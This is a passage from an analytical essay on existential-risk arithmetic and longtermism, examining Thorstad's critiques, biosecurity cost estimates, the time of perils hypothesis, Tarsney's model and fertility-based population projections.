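Growth in value strengthens the longtermist's case in every column of the table, but most where risk is low. With quadratic growth, a person who thinks the risk is 20% should value the same relative cut in risk about 11,000 times less than a person who thinks it is 0.2%. In the Simple Model, the value of a relative cut doesn't depend on how high the risk is, but the faster value grows, the more a higher risk lowers the value of the cut.

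Exponential growth can make the sum infinite. If value grows by 25% a century, or about 0.22% a year, growth exactly offsets a 20% extinction risk per century, so each century adds as much expected value as the one before. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. At 2.1% a year, world GDP per person would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries, and a millionfold increase in wealth doesn't make people a million times happier.

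But growth doesn't have to go on forever to matter. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) argues that an advanced civilisation could create immense value even if it were bound to destroy itself after 10,000 years. Thorstad's method allows for this. Suppose that risk stays at 20% a century, but that after ten centuries humanity fills the Solar System with 10¹⁹ lives per century, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use. If we survive this century, we can expect about 5 × 10¹⁸ future lives, a hundred million times as many as on an Earth that holds ten billion lives per century. If settlement takes a hundred centuries instead, it adds only about 10¹⁰ lives to the 5 × 10¹⁰ we could expect on Earth. Thorstad's low values therefore depend on slow expansion as well as on lasting risk. He acknowledges that timing matters, and doubts that humanity will expand so aggressively.

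People today might also make later centuries safer, for example by founding institutions that guard against catastrophe. In the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth Nv. Removing a fraction f of the risk in every century, forever, is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r

If existential risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century is worth five-ninths of a century. That is less than six times the value of the same cut in this century alone, because humanity will probably never reach most of the centuries made safer. A 90% cut in every century is worth 45 centuries. The value grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would eliminate existential risk for all time.

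### A $250 billion programme against pandemics

Thorstad tests his argument on a published estimate that Greaves and MacAskill also drew on. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, ask what it would cost to save a year of life by bringing the world's health systems up to international standards. They use the formula

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

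C is the cost of a century of protection, which they estimate at $250 billion. N is the expected number of extinction-level biological catastrophes in a century, and R is the share of them that the programme prevents, which they set at 1%. L is the number of life-years that extinction would destroy. They assume that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for 1.6 million years, and round L to 10¹⁶.

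They estimate N in three ways. The first uses an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 were 0.05% from natural pandemics and 2% from engineered ones. For the second, they start from the chance that laboratory research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic, and assume that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe. For the third, they extrapolate from the death tolls of past terrorist attacks and wars to events that kill more than five billion people, and assume that a tenth of those events would lead to extinction.

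Thorstad keeps these inputs but adds a constant total risk r from all sources. He first assumes the programme prevents 1% of biological catastrophes in every century, and then that it does so only in this century.

| Dollars per life-year | Original | r = 20%, every century | r = 1%, every century | r = 20%, this century | r = 1%, this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.125 to 5 | 50 to 200 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 250 to 1,000 | 13 to 50 |
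| Laboratory research | 31 to 1,600 | 12,500 to 625,000 | 30 to 1,500 | 60,000 to 3.1 million | 3,000 to 150,000 |
| Past attacks and wars | 18 to 50 | 7,100 to 20,000 | 18 to 50 | 35,000 to 100,000 | 1,800 to 5,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best work in global health. If the programme protects only this century, it costs more than that per life-year in every row except the survey row at a total risk of 1%.

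The survey row contains two errors. Thorstad gives the lower survey risk as 0.005 catastrophes per century, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 0.0005, so the upper figure in each of his four columns should be ten times higher. The $13 figure should be $25, because biological risk can't be greater than a total risk of 1%. Both corrections make the programme look worse, which strengthens his argument.

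A more serious problem is that Thorstad reads the original estimate as a cut in every century's risk. It seems to be a cut in this century's risk only, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the $250 billion as the price of one century's protection and count the catastrophes expected in one century. If so, the original column should be compared directly with the last two, and the whole difference comes from how long humanity can expect to last. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's rounded figure for L implies 10,000 centuries. Once humanity has survived this century, a constant risk of 20% per century leaves an average of five more, and a risk of 1% leaves a hundred. Costs therefore rise by a factor of 2,000 in the first case and 100 in the second.

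If the programme cuts risk for only one century, Thorstad's formula simplifies to a cost of $25 × r/b per life-year, where r is the total extinction risk and b is the part that comes from biology. The level of risk drops out, as it did in the Simple Model, so the cost depends only on biology's share of the total. The programme matches the $100 benchmark if pathogens account for a quarter of all extinction risk. It is at most four times as good as the benchmark, which happens if pathogens account for all of the risk.

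### Why the averages don't multiply

In a footnote, Thorstad raises another problem with the formula. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate N, L and R separately and then multiply them, but N and L depend on each other, because humanity has a shorter future if catastrophes are frequent.

The error can be large. Suppose a dangerous world, with a biological risk of 2% a century and an average of five centuries left, is as likely as a safe one, with a biological risk of one in a million a century and an average of 10,000 centuries left. Multiplying the average risk by the average future gives an expected loss of about 50 centuries. The correct expected loss is 0.055 centuries, about 900 times smaller.

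Dependence between the factors can also make an estimate too low. A society that is good at using $250 billion to prevent pandemics may be good at avoiding other catastrophes too. R would then be highest in the worlds with the longest futures, and multiplying separate averages would understate the benefit. Ord found this point more intriguing than Thorstad's main criticisms and wished Thorstad had developed it.

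### The AI estimate with later risks included

Greaves and MacAskill's largest figure was for AI safety, where they guessed that spending $1 billion would lower the probability of catastrophe this century by one in 100,000, or 0.001 percentage points. The following calculation, which is in neither Thorstad nor Greaves and MacAskill, combines that guess with the Simple Model's value for an absolute cut in risk, fv/r, and assumes ten billion lives per century.

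If r is 20%, $1 billion saves 10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁰ ÷ 0.2 = 500,000 lives in expectation. That is 0.05 lives per $100, twice the 0.025 that bednets save. If r is 0.1%, each $100 saves 10 lives, 400 times as many as bednets. The ratio was 4 × 10¹³ on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate and 4,000 on their restricted estimate.

At a risk of 20%, AI safety still does more good than nets, but strong longtermism requires its far-future benefit to be "many times greater" than what nets achieve in the near future. Of the 0.05 lives, 0.01 belong to this century and 0.04 to later ones, so the far-future benefit is only 1.6 times that of nets. At a risk of 0.1%, almost all of the benefit lies in later centuries, and it is about 400 times that of nets.

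The margin of 2 assumes that $1 billion still cuts extinction risk by only 0.001 percentage points when the total risk is 20%, which few pessimists would accept. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, the risk from AI was only 0.1%, and $1 billion removed a hundredth of it. Someone who thinks the total risk is 20% may well attribute half of it to AI. If $1 billion still removes a hundredth of the AI risk, the cut is 0.1 percentage points, each $100 saves 5 lives, and the margin is 200. Pessimism about the risk a project addresses makes the project look better, while pessimism about other risks makes it look worse. Even so, the pessimist's margin is far below 10¹³ in both versions.

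### Mistakes or different assumptions?

In his comments on Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord objects to the word "mistakes". The title alludes to Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", which criticised the way people count moral reasons, such as crediting each member of a group with an equal share of the good they do together. Ord says that Thorstad keeps the same moral mathematics, a large sum over the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and only replaces some assumptions about how risk and population will change. He thinks the new assumptions are more misleading than the originals. Ord finds it reasonable to suppose that humanity will last as long as a typical species, and says that "risk staying high would be a more contentious assumption". Someone replied by asking why, and called this the heart of the disagreement.

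Ord is right about the formula, because Δp × V is correct as long as V is the expected value of the future given that humanity survives this century, with all later risks taken into account. Greaves and MacAskill's N is already an expected number of lives, so calculating it by averaging over those risks leaves nothing out. But the estimate then depends on a strong assumption about how safe later centuries will be. With ten billion lives per century, even the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives requires humanity to survive for 10,000 centuries on average. If risk were constant, it would have to be 0.01% a century, less than a thousandth of Ord's estimate for this century.

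It is fairer to call it a mistake when a single calculation combines a high risk now with a very long future and doesn't explain why the risk would fall. Millett and Snyder-Beattie do this with their survey figures. If engineered pandemics carried a 2% risk of extinction every century, humanity would last about 50 centuries on average, even if nothing else threatened it, but they assume 10,000. Their other two methods avoid the problem, at least for biological risk, because the highest estimates are close to 0.01% a century, which is compatible with a future of roughly the length they assume. To use the survey figures, they would need a reason to think that the risk will fall, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts, or at least some probability that it will. Anyone who accepts both Ord's one in six and a future of 10¹⁴ lives would need the same.

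## Can a small chance of lasting safety restore the large estimate?

The time of perils hypothesis would let a longtermist believe that extinction risk is high today and still expect a very long future. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad gives the hypothesis a precise form. Danger lasts for N centuries, counting this one, and each of them carries a risk r. If humanity survives them all, the risk falls to a much lower level, r₂, and stays there for good. By the reasoning of the Simple Model, a world that has reached safety is worth S = v(1 − r₂)/r₂, where v is the value of one century. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

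fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first term is the value the action adds during the dangerous centuries, which is at most fv. Only the second term can be very large. It is the extra chance of surviving this century (fr), times the chance of surviving the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries, times the value of a safe future.

Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower this century's risk by 0.001 percentage points. If there are ten billion lives per century and the risk stays at 20% per century forever, each $100 saves 0.05 lives, twice as many as bednets. If the risk instead stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.01% per century, the future after the drop holds about 10¹⁴ lives. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the second dangerous century, so the $1 billion saves 10⁻⁵ × 0.8 × 10¹⁴ = 800 million lives. That is 80 lives per $100, or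 3,200 times as many as bednets, which is close to the ratio for Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. If the danger lasts for 20 centuries, humanity has only a 1.4% chance of surviving the 19 after this one, and each $100 saves about 1.5 lives.

| Lives per $100, by length of the danger | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later risk of 1% a century | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
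| Later risk of 0.1% | 8.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Later risk of 0.01% | 80 | 41 | 13 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

The estimate is large only if the danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so she should try hard to survive until Monday. The second faces it for a year, so he will almost certainly die whatever he does and would do better to enjoy the days he has.

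### Averaging over models

Nobody has to choose between these models. Suppose someone thinks it 99% likely that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and gives the remaining 1% to the model with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%. The expected number of lives saved per $100 is

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 80 ≈ 0.85

which is a margin of 34 over bednets. About 94% of that value comes from the scenario she considers very unlikely.

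Averaging the risks before calculating the expected value would be a mistake. Her average risk for later centuries is about 19.8%, and a constant risk of 19.8% gives 0.05 lives per $100, the same estimate she would get without the safe scenario. The value of the future is roughly inversely proportional to the risk, so a small chance of a very low risk raises the expected value much more than it lowers the average risk.

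The credence she needs in the safe scenario depends on how long the danger would last and how many lives a safe future would hold. To reach a margin of ten, she must give the two-century model a credence of about 0.25%. If she thinks the danger would last 20 centuries even in the safe scenario, she needs about 14%. But if a safe future would hold 10²⁴ lives, as in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, a credence of one in a trillion produces the same 0.85 lives per $100 that 1% produces with 10¹⁴. Evidence about future safety could plausibly move someone's credence above or below 0.25%, but it is hard to imagine evidence that would settle which side of one in a trillion it should be on.

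### Why would the risk fall?

Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 (0.01%) over the next century. For the total risk to fall that low, man-made risk would have to almost disappear, or natural risk would have to fall as well. People who believe in a time of perils have suggested several ways the total risk could fall this far.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea, thought that humanity had become powerful without becoming wise, and that it would be safe once its wisdom caught up. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why these virtues should grow so much or how they would lower the risk so far. On unity, he points out that a world government would care about only twenty times as many people as the government of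 a country with 5% of the world's population. The increase would be smaller still for China and India, which each have more than 15%. But the risk would have to fall from 20% to 0.01%, a factor of 2,000. The comparison is loose, since a motive twenty times stronger might cut the risk by much more or much less than twenty times. His point about patience is more convincing. Unless voters themselves become more patient, they may well reject any government that makes great sacrifices for people in the distant future.

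Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic argument in 2020, which Thorstad considers among the best. In Aschenbrenner's model, one part of the economy produces consumption goods, C, and another produces safety, H. Existential risk at any time is

δ × Cᵋ ÷ Hᵝ

where δ sets the overall level of risk, ε measures how strongly consumption raises it, and β how strongly safety lowers it. As people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption does less for them, and they have more to lose if civilisation ends. A society that allocated its resources optimally would therefore move workers and research from consumption to safety. Aschenbrenner proves that under a range of conditions the risk rises for a time, perhaps for centuries, and then falls exponentially towards zero, which leaves a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution, which they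 call the environmental Kuznets curve.

Thorstad objects that pessimists mainly fear risks from new technology, such as engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, rather than from consumption. In the model, technology is an input to both sectors, so results proved for consumption may not carry over. Research on safety can also be dangerous. A society that learned to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks that developing this ability would be a bad idea for now. Finally, Aschenbrenner's result assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. A country that pays for protection against extinction gets only a small part of the benefit, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to the others. The model therefore supports the claim that a rich civilisation could make itself safe much more strongly than the claim that ours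 will.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two worlds in quick succession. But these natural risks make up a tiny part of Ord's total of one in six, and he puts the risk from climate change at only one in a thousand. Thorstad doubts that an AI system able to take over the Earth would spare a colony on Mars. Settlements in other star systems would be safer, because even at the speed of light a threat would take years to reach them. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* thinks that a civilisation spread across several systems would soon be almost impossible to destroy. That may be right, but Thorstad expects spreading that far to take many millennia. If 50 dangerous centuries come first, even a later risk of 0.01% adds almost nothing to the value of acting now.

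Thorstad mentions artificial intelligence as a source of safety only in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*. He says there that it might end the time of perils by bringing civilisation under the control of a single entity, but that the subject is too large for the paper. This is a serious gap, because his critics rely on AI more than anything else. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, admits that humanity's long-run prospects look poor without "a real game-changer". His follow-up, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, suggests that a benevolent superintelligence with a permanent advantage over every rival could be one.

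Rendall also argues that a constant rate misrepresents the danger from AI itself. Nuclear war is a state risk, which humanity runs for as long as the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligence may be a transition risk, which ends once humanity has survived the transition. Superintelligence may also be impossible to build, in which case that risk never existed.

Separating one-time risks from recurring ones makes less difference than it seems to. Suppose that half of this century's 20% risk comes from a single transition to advanced AI. If humanity survives, later centuries carry a risk of about 10%, and $100 saves 0.1 lives instead of 0.05. To bring the estimate near 80 lives, AI must also suppress the remaining dangers for about a million years. A system with that much power might also make its own values permanent, and the safe future would then be worth having only if those values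 were good.

### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks how quickly the effects of an action can fade before helping people now becomes the better choice. He compares two uses of $1 million. The first is public health programmes in poor countries. Using GiveWell's figures for vitamin A supplements, he estimates that these would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (a year of life in full health counts as one), and he takes this amount as his unit of value. The second is reducing existential risk, for which he counts only the benefits that arrive more than 1,000 years from now.

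Those benefits stop at what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. A negative one is a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the money helped to save. A positive one is the arrival of a replacement, either another intelligent species that evolves on Earth or a civilisation from elsewhere, which would have filled the gap if humanity had died out. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by time t is e⁻ʳᵗ. In slightly simplified notation, the value of the spending is

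p × ∫ [a + b × n(t)] × e⁻ʳᵗ dt

with t running from the year 3022, when Tarsney's far future begins, until the last stars burn out about 10¹⁴ years later. Here p is the increase in the probability that humanity survives its next thousand years, a is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, b is the yearly value of each settled star system, and n(t) is the number of systems settled by time t.

Tarsney chooses most of his figures to be unfavourable to longtermism. For p, he assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work people will do in that time, so he sets p at two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that Earth continues to produce six billion good years of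 life per year and that each settled star supports 300 million people.

In the cubic growth model, people start to settle other stars in 3022 and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. Since the integral of t³e⁻ʳᵗ is 6/r⁴, cutting the rate of nullifying events, r, to a tenth makes the spending about ten thousand times more valuable, at least while settlement is confined to the Milky Way. In the steady state model, humanity never leaves the Solar System and its value per year stays constant. The integral ends after 500 million years, when the Sun may have made the Earth uninhabitable. Cutting the rate to a tenth then makes the spending at most ten times more valuable.

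| Nullifying events per year | Value with cubic growth | Value in a steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

A value above 1 means the spending does more good than public health. With cubic growth, the value exceeds 1 when the rate is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3% a century, which Tarsney considers plausible but far from obvious. In a steady state, the rate must be below 0.000000012 a year, or about one in a million per century. He points out that the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone exceed that.

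The second threshold is so low mainly because p is so small. If $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the Solar System eventually supports a hundred times as much value per year as the Earth does now, the steady-state threshold rises to 0.006 a year, or about 45% a century. Many longtermists would still consider one in ten billion cautious. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI safety implies that each $1 million would reduce this century's risk alone by one in a hundred million.

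Tarsney assumes a constant rate of risk only after the first thousand years, by which time a period of danger could be over. He doubts that we should expect the risk to fall much after that, because many of the risks that worry people most today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, and later technology may bring others. In a 2022 critique of the paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that the model allows for fading effects only after assuming that the money makes a difference for a thousand years. Someone who doubts that people can predict the effects of their actions over such a period will reject his value for p before considering the integral. That value is very small, but Tarsney derives it from a guess about what humanity could do with perfect cooperation, not from evidence about actual projects.

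### What if settlers take their time?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad recalculates Tarsney's threshold with slower settlement. Tarsney assumes that settlers move on to new stars as fast as their ships can carry them, but demographers would expect people to stay on a new planet until they had used up its best opportunities and it had begun to feel crowded. If each planet takes 1,000 years to fill, the threshold in the cubic growth model falls from 0.000135 to 0.0000145 a year, or 0.145% a century.

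Tarsney's formula would give roughly that threshold if the frontier moved twenty times more slowly, so that humanity had reached about 7,500 times fewer stars by any given date. A larger p can cancel this large loss. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the threshold would return to 0.000135. Tarsney cites one estimate that implies a much larger p, 10⁻⁷. Thorstad's recalculation is therefore a problem for anyone who accepts Tarsney's lowest figure for p, but much less of one for anyone who thinks work on existential risk is reasonably effective.

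### When nobody knows the rate

We could use the thresholds to decide what to do if we knew r, but we don't. *Extinction risk and longtermism* illustrates why this uncertainty matters with the Stern Review on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of it, 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting that long is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Averaging the rates first would give 0.4%.

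Tarsney explains in a footnote why uncertainty about the rate has the same effect as a falling rate. If humanity is still here in 10,000 years, that will be strong evidence that the rate was low all along. So even if the true rate never changes, someone who doesn't know it should apply a lower rate to later periods than to earlier ones.

To include this uncertainty, Tarsney sets minimum credences, below which he thinks a person would be overconfident. He assigns a probability of at least one in a thousand to the cubic growth model and, if that model is right, at least one in a thousand to a rate of one in a million per year or less. At that rate the spending is worth 47 million units, so the combined one-in-a-million chance is worth 47 units. He also considers a scenario in which each star powers computers that run the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives at a time. According to Thornley's summary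 of the paper, adding a one-in-a-million credence in this scenario makes the spending more than a hundred billion times as good as public health.

These minimum credences are Tarsney's own judgement, as he admits. An anonymous reviewer told him that the probability of the computer scenario might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and nothing in the model shows that this is wrong. Friedman and colleagues object that the method includes a small chance of an enormously good future but assumes that all the other futures are not bad on average, though settlers could also fill the galaxy with factory farms or with computers that run miserable lives. They think the good futures probably still outweigh the bad ones, but showing this requires an argument about what the future will be like, which minimum credences don't provide.

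### Who has to argue for the probability?

In December 2025, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used the same reasoning against Thorstad in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The blogger supposes that there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring existential risk close to zero and, if it could, only a 10% chance that people who avoided one catastrophe would survive long enough to do so. Together these probabilities make preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable. But if the future has a 0.01% chance of containing 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and dividing it by a hundred makes no practical difference.

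The post also gives a more general argument. Thorstad's models yield modest values because the probability of reaching a distant century falls about as fast as the value accumulates. Anyone who isn't certain of such a model must give some credence to models in which the probability falls more slowly, and those models will dominate the average.

The philosopher Richard Chappell had made a similar point in a comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, where he criticised academic opponents of longtermism for neglecting uncertainty about their models and praised Tarsney for including it. In a later post, "Rule high stakes in, not out", he argued that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, however many credible models imply low stakes. A critic must therefore show that the time of perils is vanishingly improbable, not just that the arguments for it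 are inconclusive.

Thorstad replied to both of them on 26 December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He calls their strategy the "nontrivial probability gambit". He says they assign the claim that the risk will fall a probability large enough for longtermism to succeed, without offering new evidence for it. Anyone can do the same for any claim. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols endlessly, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless detailed stories about the far future, and since they exclude one another, most must be extremely improbable.

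The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims. Thorstad lists four: existential risk is now 10 to 20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to give all four together a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵.

Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said that he had only explained how expected value works, and that *High risk, low reward* had argued that the case for the time of perils is inconclusive, not that its probability is negligible. He also found the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. Another commenter thought the real disagreement was over how probable the time of perils is, and would probably side with Chappell against anyone who put the probability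 below about one in 10,000.

Chappell is right about the logic. In the AI safety example, a 1% credence in a short period of danger raises the margin over bednets from 2 to 34, so most of the expected value remains if a critic shows only that the hypothesis is probably false. The comparison with Christmas carols is also unfair. Several people have described ways the risk could fall, and humanity has already spent most of its history at a low level of risk, if Ord is right about natural causes. Nothing comparable supports the carols. But history provides no example of a civilisation that has dangerous technology and is permanently safe from it.

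Thorstad's four claims are not independent, either. A longtermist doesn't need the first one, because if the risk is already low and stays low, humanity has a long future anyway. And anything powerful enough to cut the risk by a factor of thousands might well last. The fourth claim is still very demanding. If safety broke down in one century out of every thousand, with a 20% risk in that century and no risk in the others, the average risk would be 0.02% a century, twice the level in the most favourable row of the table.

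A person is justified in holding a small credence in lasting safety if she can say what would make humanity safe and how soon, and if she would give up the conclusion if that credence turned out to be too low. She can meet this standard if the future is confined to Earth, since a margin of ten requires a credence of 0.25% if the danger lasts two centuries and 14% if it lasts twenty centuries. Rendall suggests a 5 to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why he hadn't said 0.5% or 50%, he replied that it was his subjective judgement. If the danger lasts two centuries, though, the exact figure hardly matters, because even 0.5% would give a margin of 18.

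With 10⁵² possible lives, Bentham's Bulldog could replace the 10% chance of lasting safety with one in a trillion and reach the same conclusion. No argument about wisdom, economic growth or AI could then change the ranking, and the case would depend entirely on the size of the imagined future and on whether a tiny chance of it should count. Thorstad's complaint is strongest on this point.

He also warns that longtermists can't use the strategy indefinitely. His book manuscript *Beyond longtermism* raises a series of objections, each meant to remove a few orders of magnitude from the estimate, an approach he calls "shedding zeroes". If a longtermist answers four independent objections by claiming a 1% chance that each is wrong, her estimate falls by a factor of 10⁸. Greaves and MacAskill's margin for AI safety would fall from 4 × 10¹³ to 400,000 on their main estimate, and their restricted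 margin of 4,000 would disappear. However, some of these deductions would count the same doubt twice, because Greaves and MacAskill's numbers of future lives already allow for a low probability of space settlement.

A credence of around 1% in lasting safety within a few centuries is hard to rule out on the evidence both sides have offered. Thorstad shows that wisdom, growth and space settlement are unproven or slow routes to safety, but *High risk, low reward* doesn't examine the possibility his critics take most seriously. A 1% credence supports a margin in the tens for a future of ten billion lives per century, provided that $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points.

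### A longer argument

Another commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepted that the blogger's reply might succeed but observed that it changes the argument. In the original version, dangerous technology could prevent a vast number of people from ever living, so we should make it less dangerous. The new version adds that the same technology, in the right hands, could reduce every other existential risk to zero, and that there is a small chance of a very large population afterwards. The new conclusion is that humanity should make the technology safe and presumably also powerful enough to remove all the other dangers.

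Thorstad's formula supports this reading. Suppose the extinction risk would otherwise be 20% per century for three centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. Ending the dangerous period one century sooner is then worth about 1,280 centuries of human life, the same as removing all of this century's risk. Longtermists who rely on the time of perils therefore have as much reason to reach lasting safety sooner as to prevent the next catastrophe, and the two aims can conflict if lasting safety depends on powerful AI. The commenter expects the added assumptions to make longtermism less attractive to many people, including its funders. Someone who doesn't believe in superintelligence could accept MacAskill's three claims about future people and Bostrom's multiplication and still reject the argument in this form.

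## How many future lives are at stake, and would they be good ones?

Even if humanity becomes safe, there may be far fewer future people than longtermists expect. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives still assumes ten billion people in every century. Thorstad objects that ten billion is an estimate of how many people the Earth could support, its carrying capacity. Demographers instead estimate how many people there are likely to be, given how many children people choose to have.

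For most of history, carrying capacity was a fair guide to population. When food became more plentiful, people had more children, until incomes fell back towards subsistence. Industrial economies broke this link. The world could now feed more people than it has, but the average number of children per woman has fallen from over five in 1965 to about 2.3. Thorstad attributes the fall to women's education and work, changing ideas about family size, and declining religious belief.

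A population needs about 2.05 children per woman to replace itself, because roughly 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. About two-thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is below that level.

### Thirty billion people

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill draws rows of stick figures, each representing ten billion people, and he would need five million figures to show everyone who could live on Earth over the next 500 million years. In *With a Whimper*, the population economists Geruso and Spears (2023) project a future that needs only two or three figures. They point out that MacAskill's drawing shows what could happen but leaves out who would bear and raise so many children.

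*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) projects the population of each of 236 countries and territories by age and sex in five-year steps, applying birth rates to women and death rates to everyone. Until 2100, it uses the rates in the United Nations' medium projection. After that, each country's fertility moves up or down by 3% every five years until it reaches a chosen long-run level, while life expectancy rises to 100.

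If world fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, the US rate in 2020, about 26 billion more people will be born, compared with roughly 120 billion born so far. The projection includes no risk of extinction. Geruso and Spears chose 1.66 as a familiar example and don't predict that the world will settle there, so they repeat the exercise with other rates.

| Long-run children per woman | Where fertility is near this level | Share of all births still to come | Future births, to the nearest 10 billion | Year births fall below 10 million |
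|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% | 30 billion | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% | 30 billion | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 15% | 20 billion | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% | 20 billion | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 14% | 20 billion | 2270 |

The total varies so little because births in a shrinking population add up to a finite number. If each woman has F children, each generation is about F/2.05 times the size of the one before, and a first generation of B births leads to B ÷ (1 − F/2.05) births in all. If three billion people are born in the first thirty years after 2100, total births after 2100 come to about 16 billion if F is 1.66, and 25 billion if it is 1.8. The total rises steeply only near replacement, reaching about 120 billion if F is 2.0 and growing without limit at 2.05.

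In the AI safety example, $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If 30 billion future lives are at stake, the money saves 10⁻⁵ × 3 × 10¹⁰ = 300,000 of them in expectation, or 0.03 per $100, which is slightly more than the 0.025 that bednets save. With 20 billion future lives, AI safety saves 0.02 per $100, which is less than bednets.

The case for strong longtermism is weaker than this comparison suggests, because many of these people will be born soon. If births average 100 million a year over the next century, ten billion of the 30 billion people will be born in that time, which Greaves and MacAskill count as the near future. The far-future benefit is then only 0.02 lives per $100, less than nets achieve.

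The same economists have not raised the figure in later work. *Depopulation and Longtermism* (2025), a summary of their chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, still gives fewer than 30 billion future lives. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), Geruso and Spears conclude that persistent low fertility is "a likely future". They add that policies to encourage births can change annual birth figures a great deal with little effect on how many children women have over their lifetimes.

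Geruso and Spears see depopulation as a threat to the long future rather than a reason to care less about it. A world with a few hundred million people might be poorer, less inventive and easier to wipe out. Thorstad concludes instead that if 30 billion people are likely but many more are possible, raising the future population could be worth much more than protecting a small one from extinction. Nobody knows how to do this yet, since no government has brought fertility back to replacement after a long period well below it.

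### If a disaster leaves the population smaller

The gap between capacity and likely population also affects Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Parfit's argument singles out extinction partly because survivors of the smaller war could repopulate the Earth. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, show that whether they would do so depends on what determines fertility. If scarce resources hold population down, survivors have more land each and raise larger families, and the population recovers. If social norms determine family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been.

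In that case, saving lives today can also have permanent effects. Alexandrie and Eden imagine saving someone with bednets for $5,000 and adding $40,000 of productive capital, so that wages and family size stay the same. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, each $100 spent this way adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives in the long run. That is more than a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemic preparedness and within a factor of four of their figure for AI safety. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the number literally, because it requires the same economic relationships to hold indefinitely. But the calculation shows that a huge N can also multiply the value of ordinary life-saving, which the bednet benchmark leaves out.

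If resources do limit population, extinction is again a special case among disasters. But a permanent increase in resources would then also permanently increase the population, so preventing extinction still isn't the only way to affect the whole future.

### Could fertility recover?

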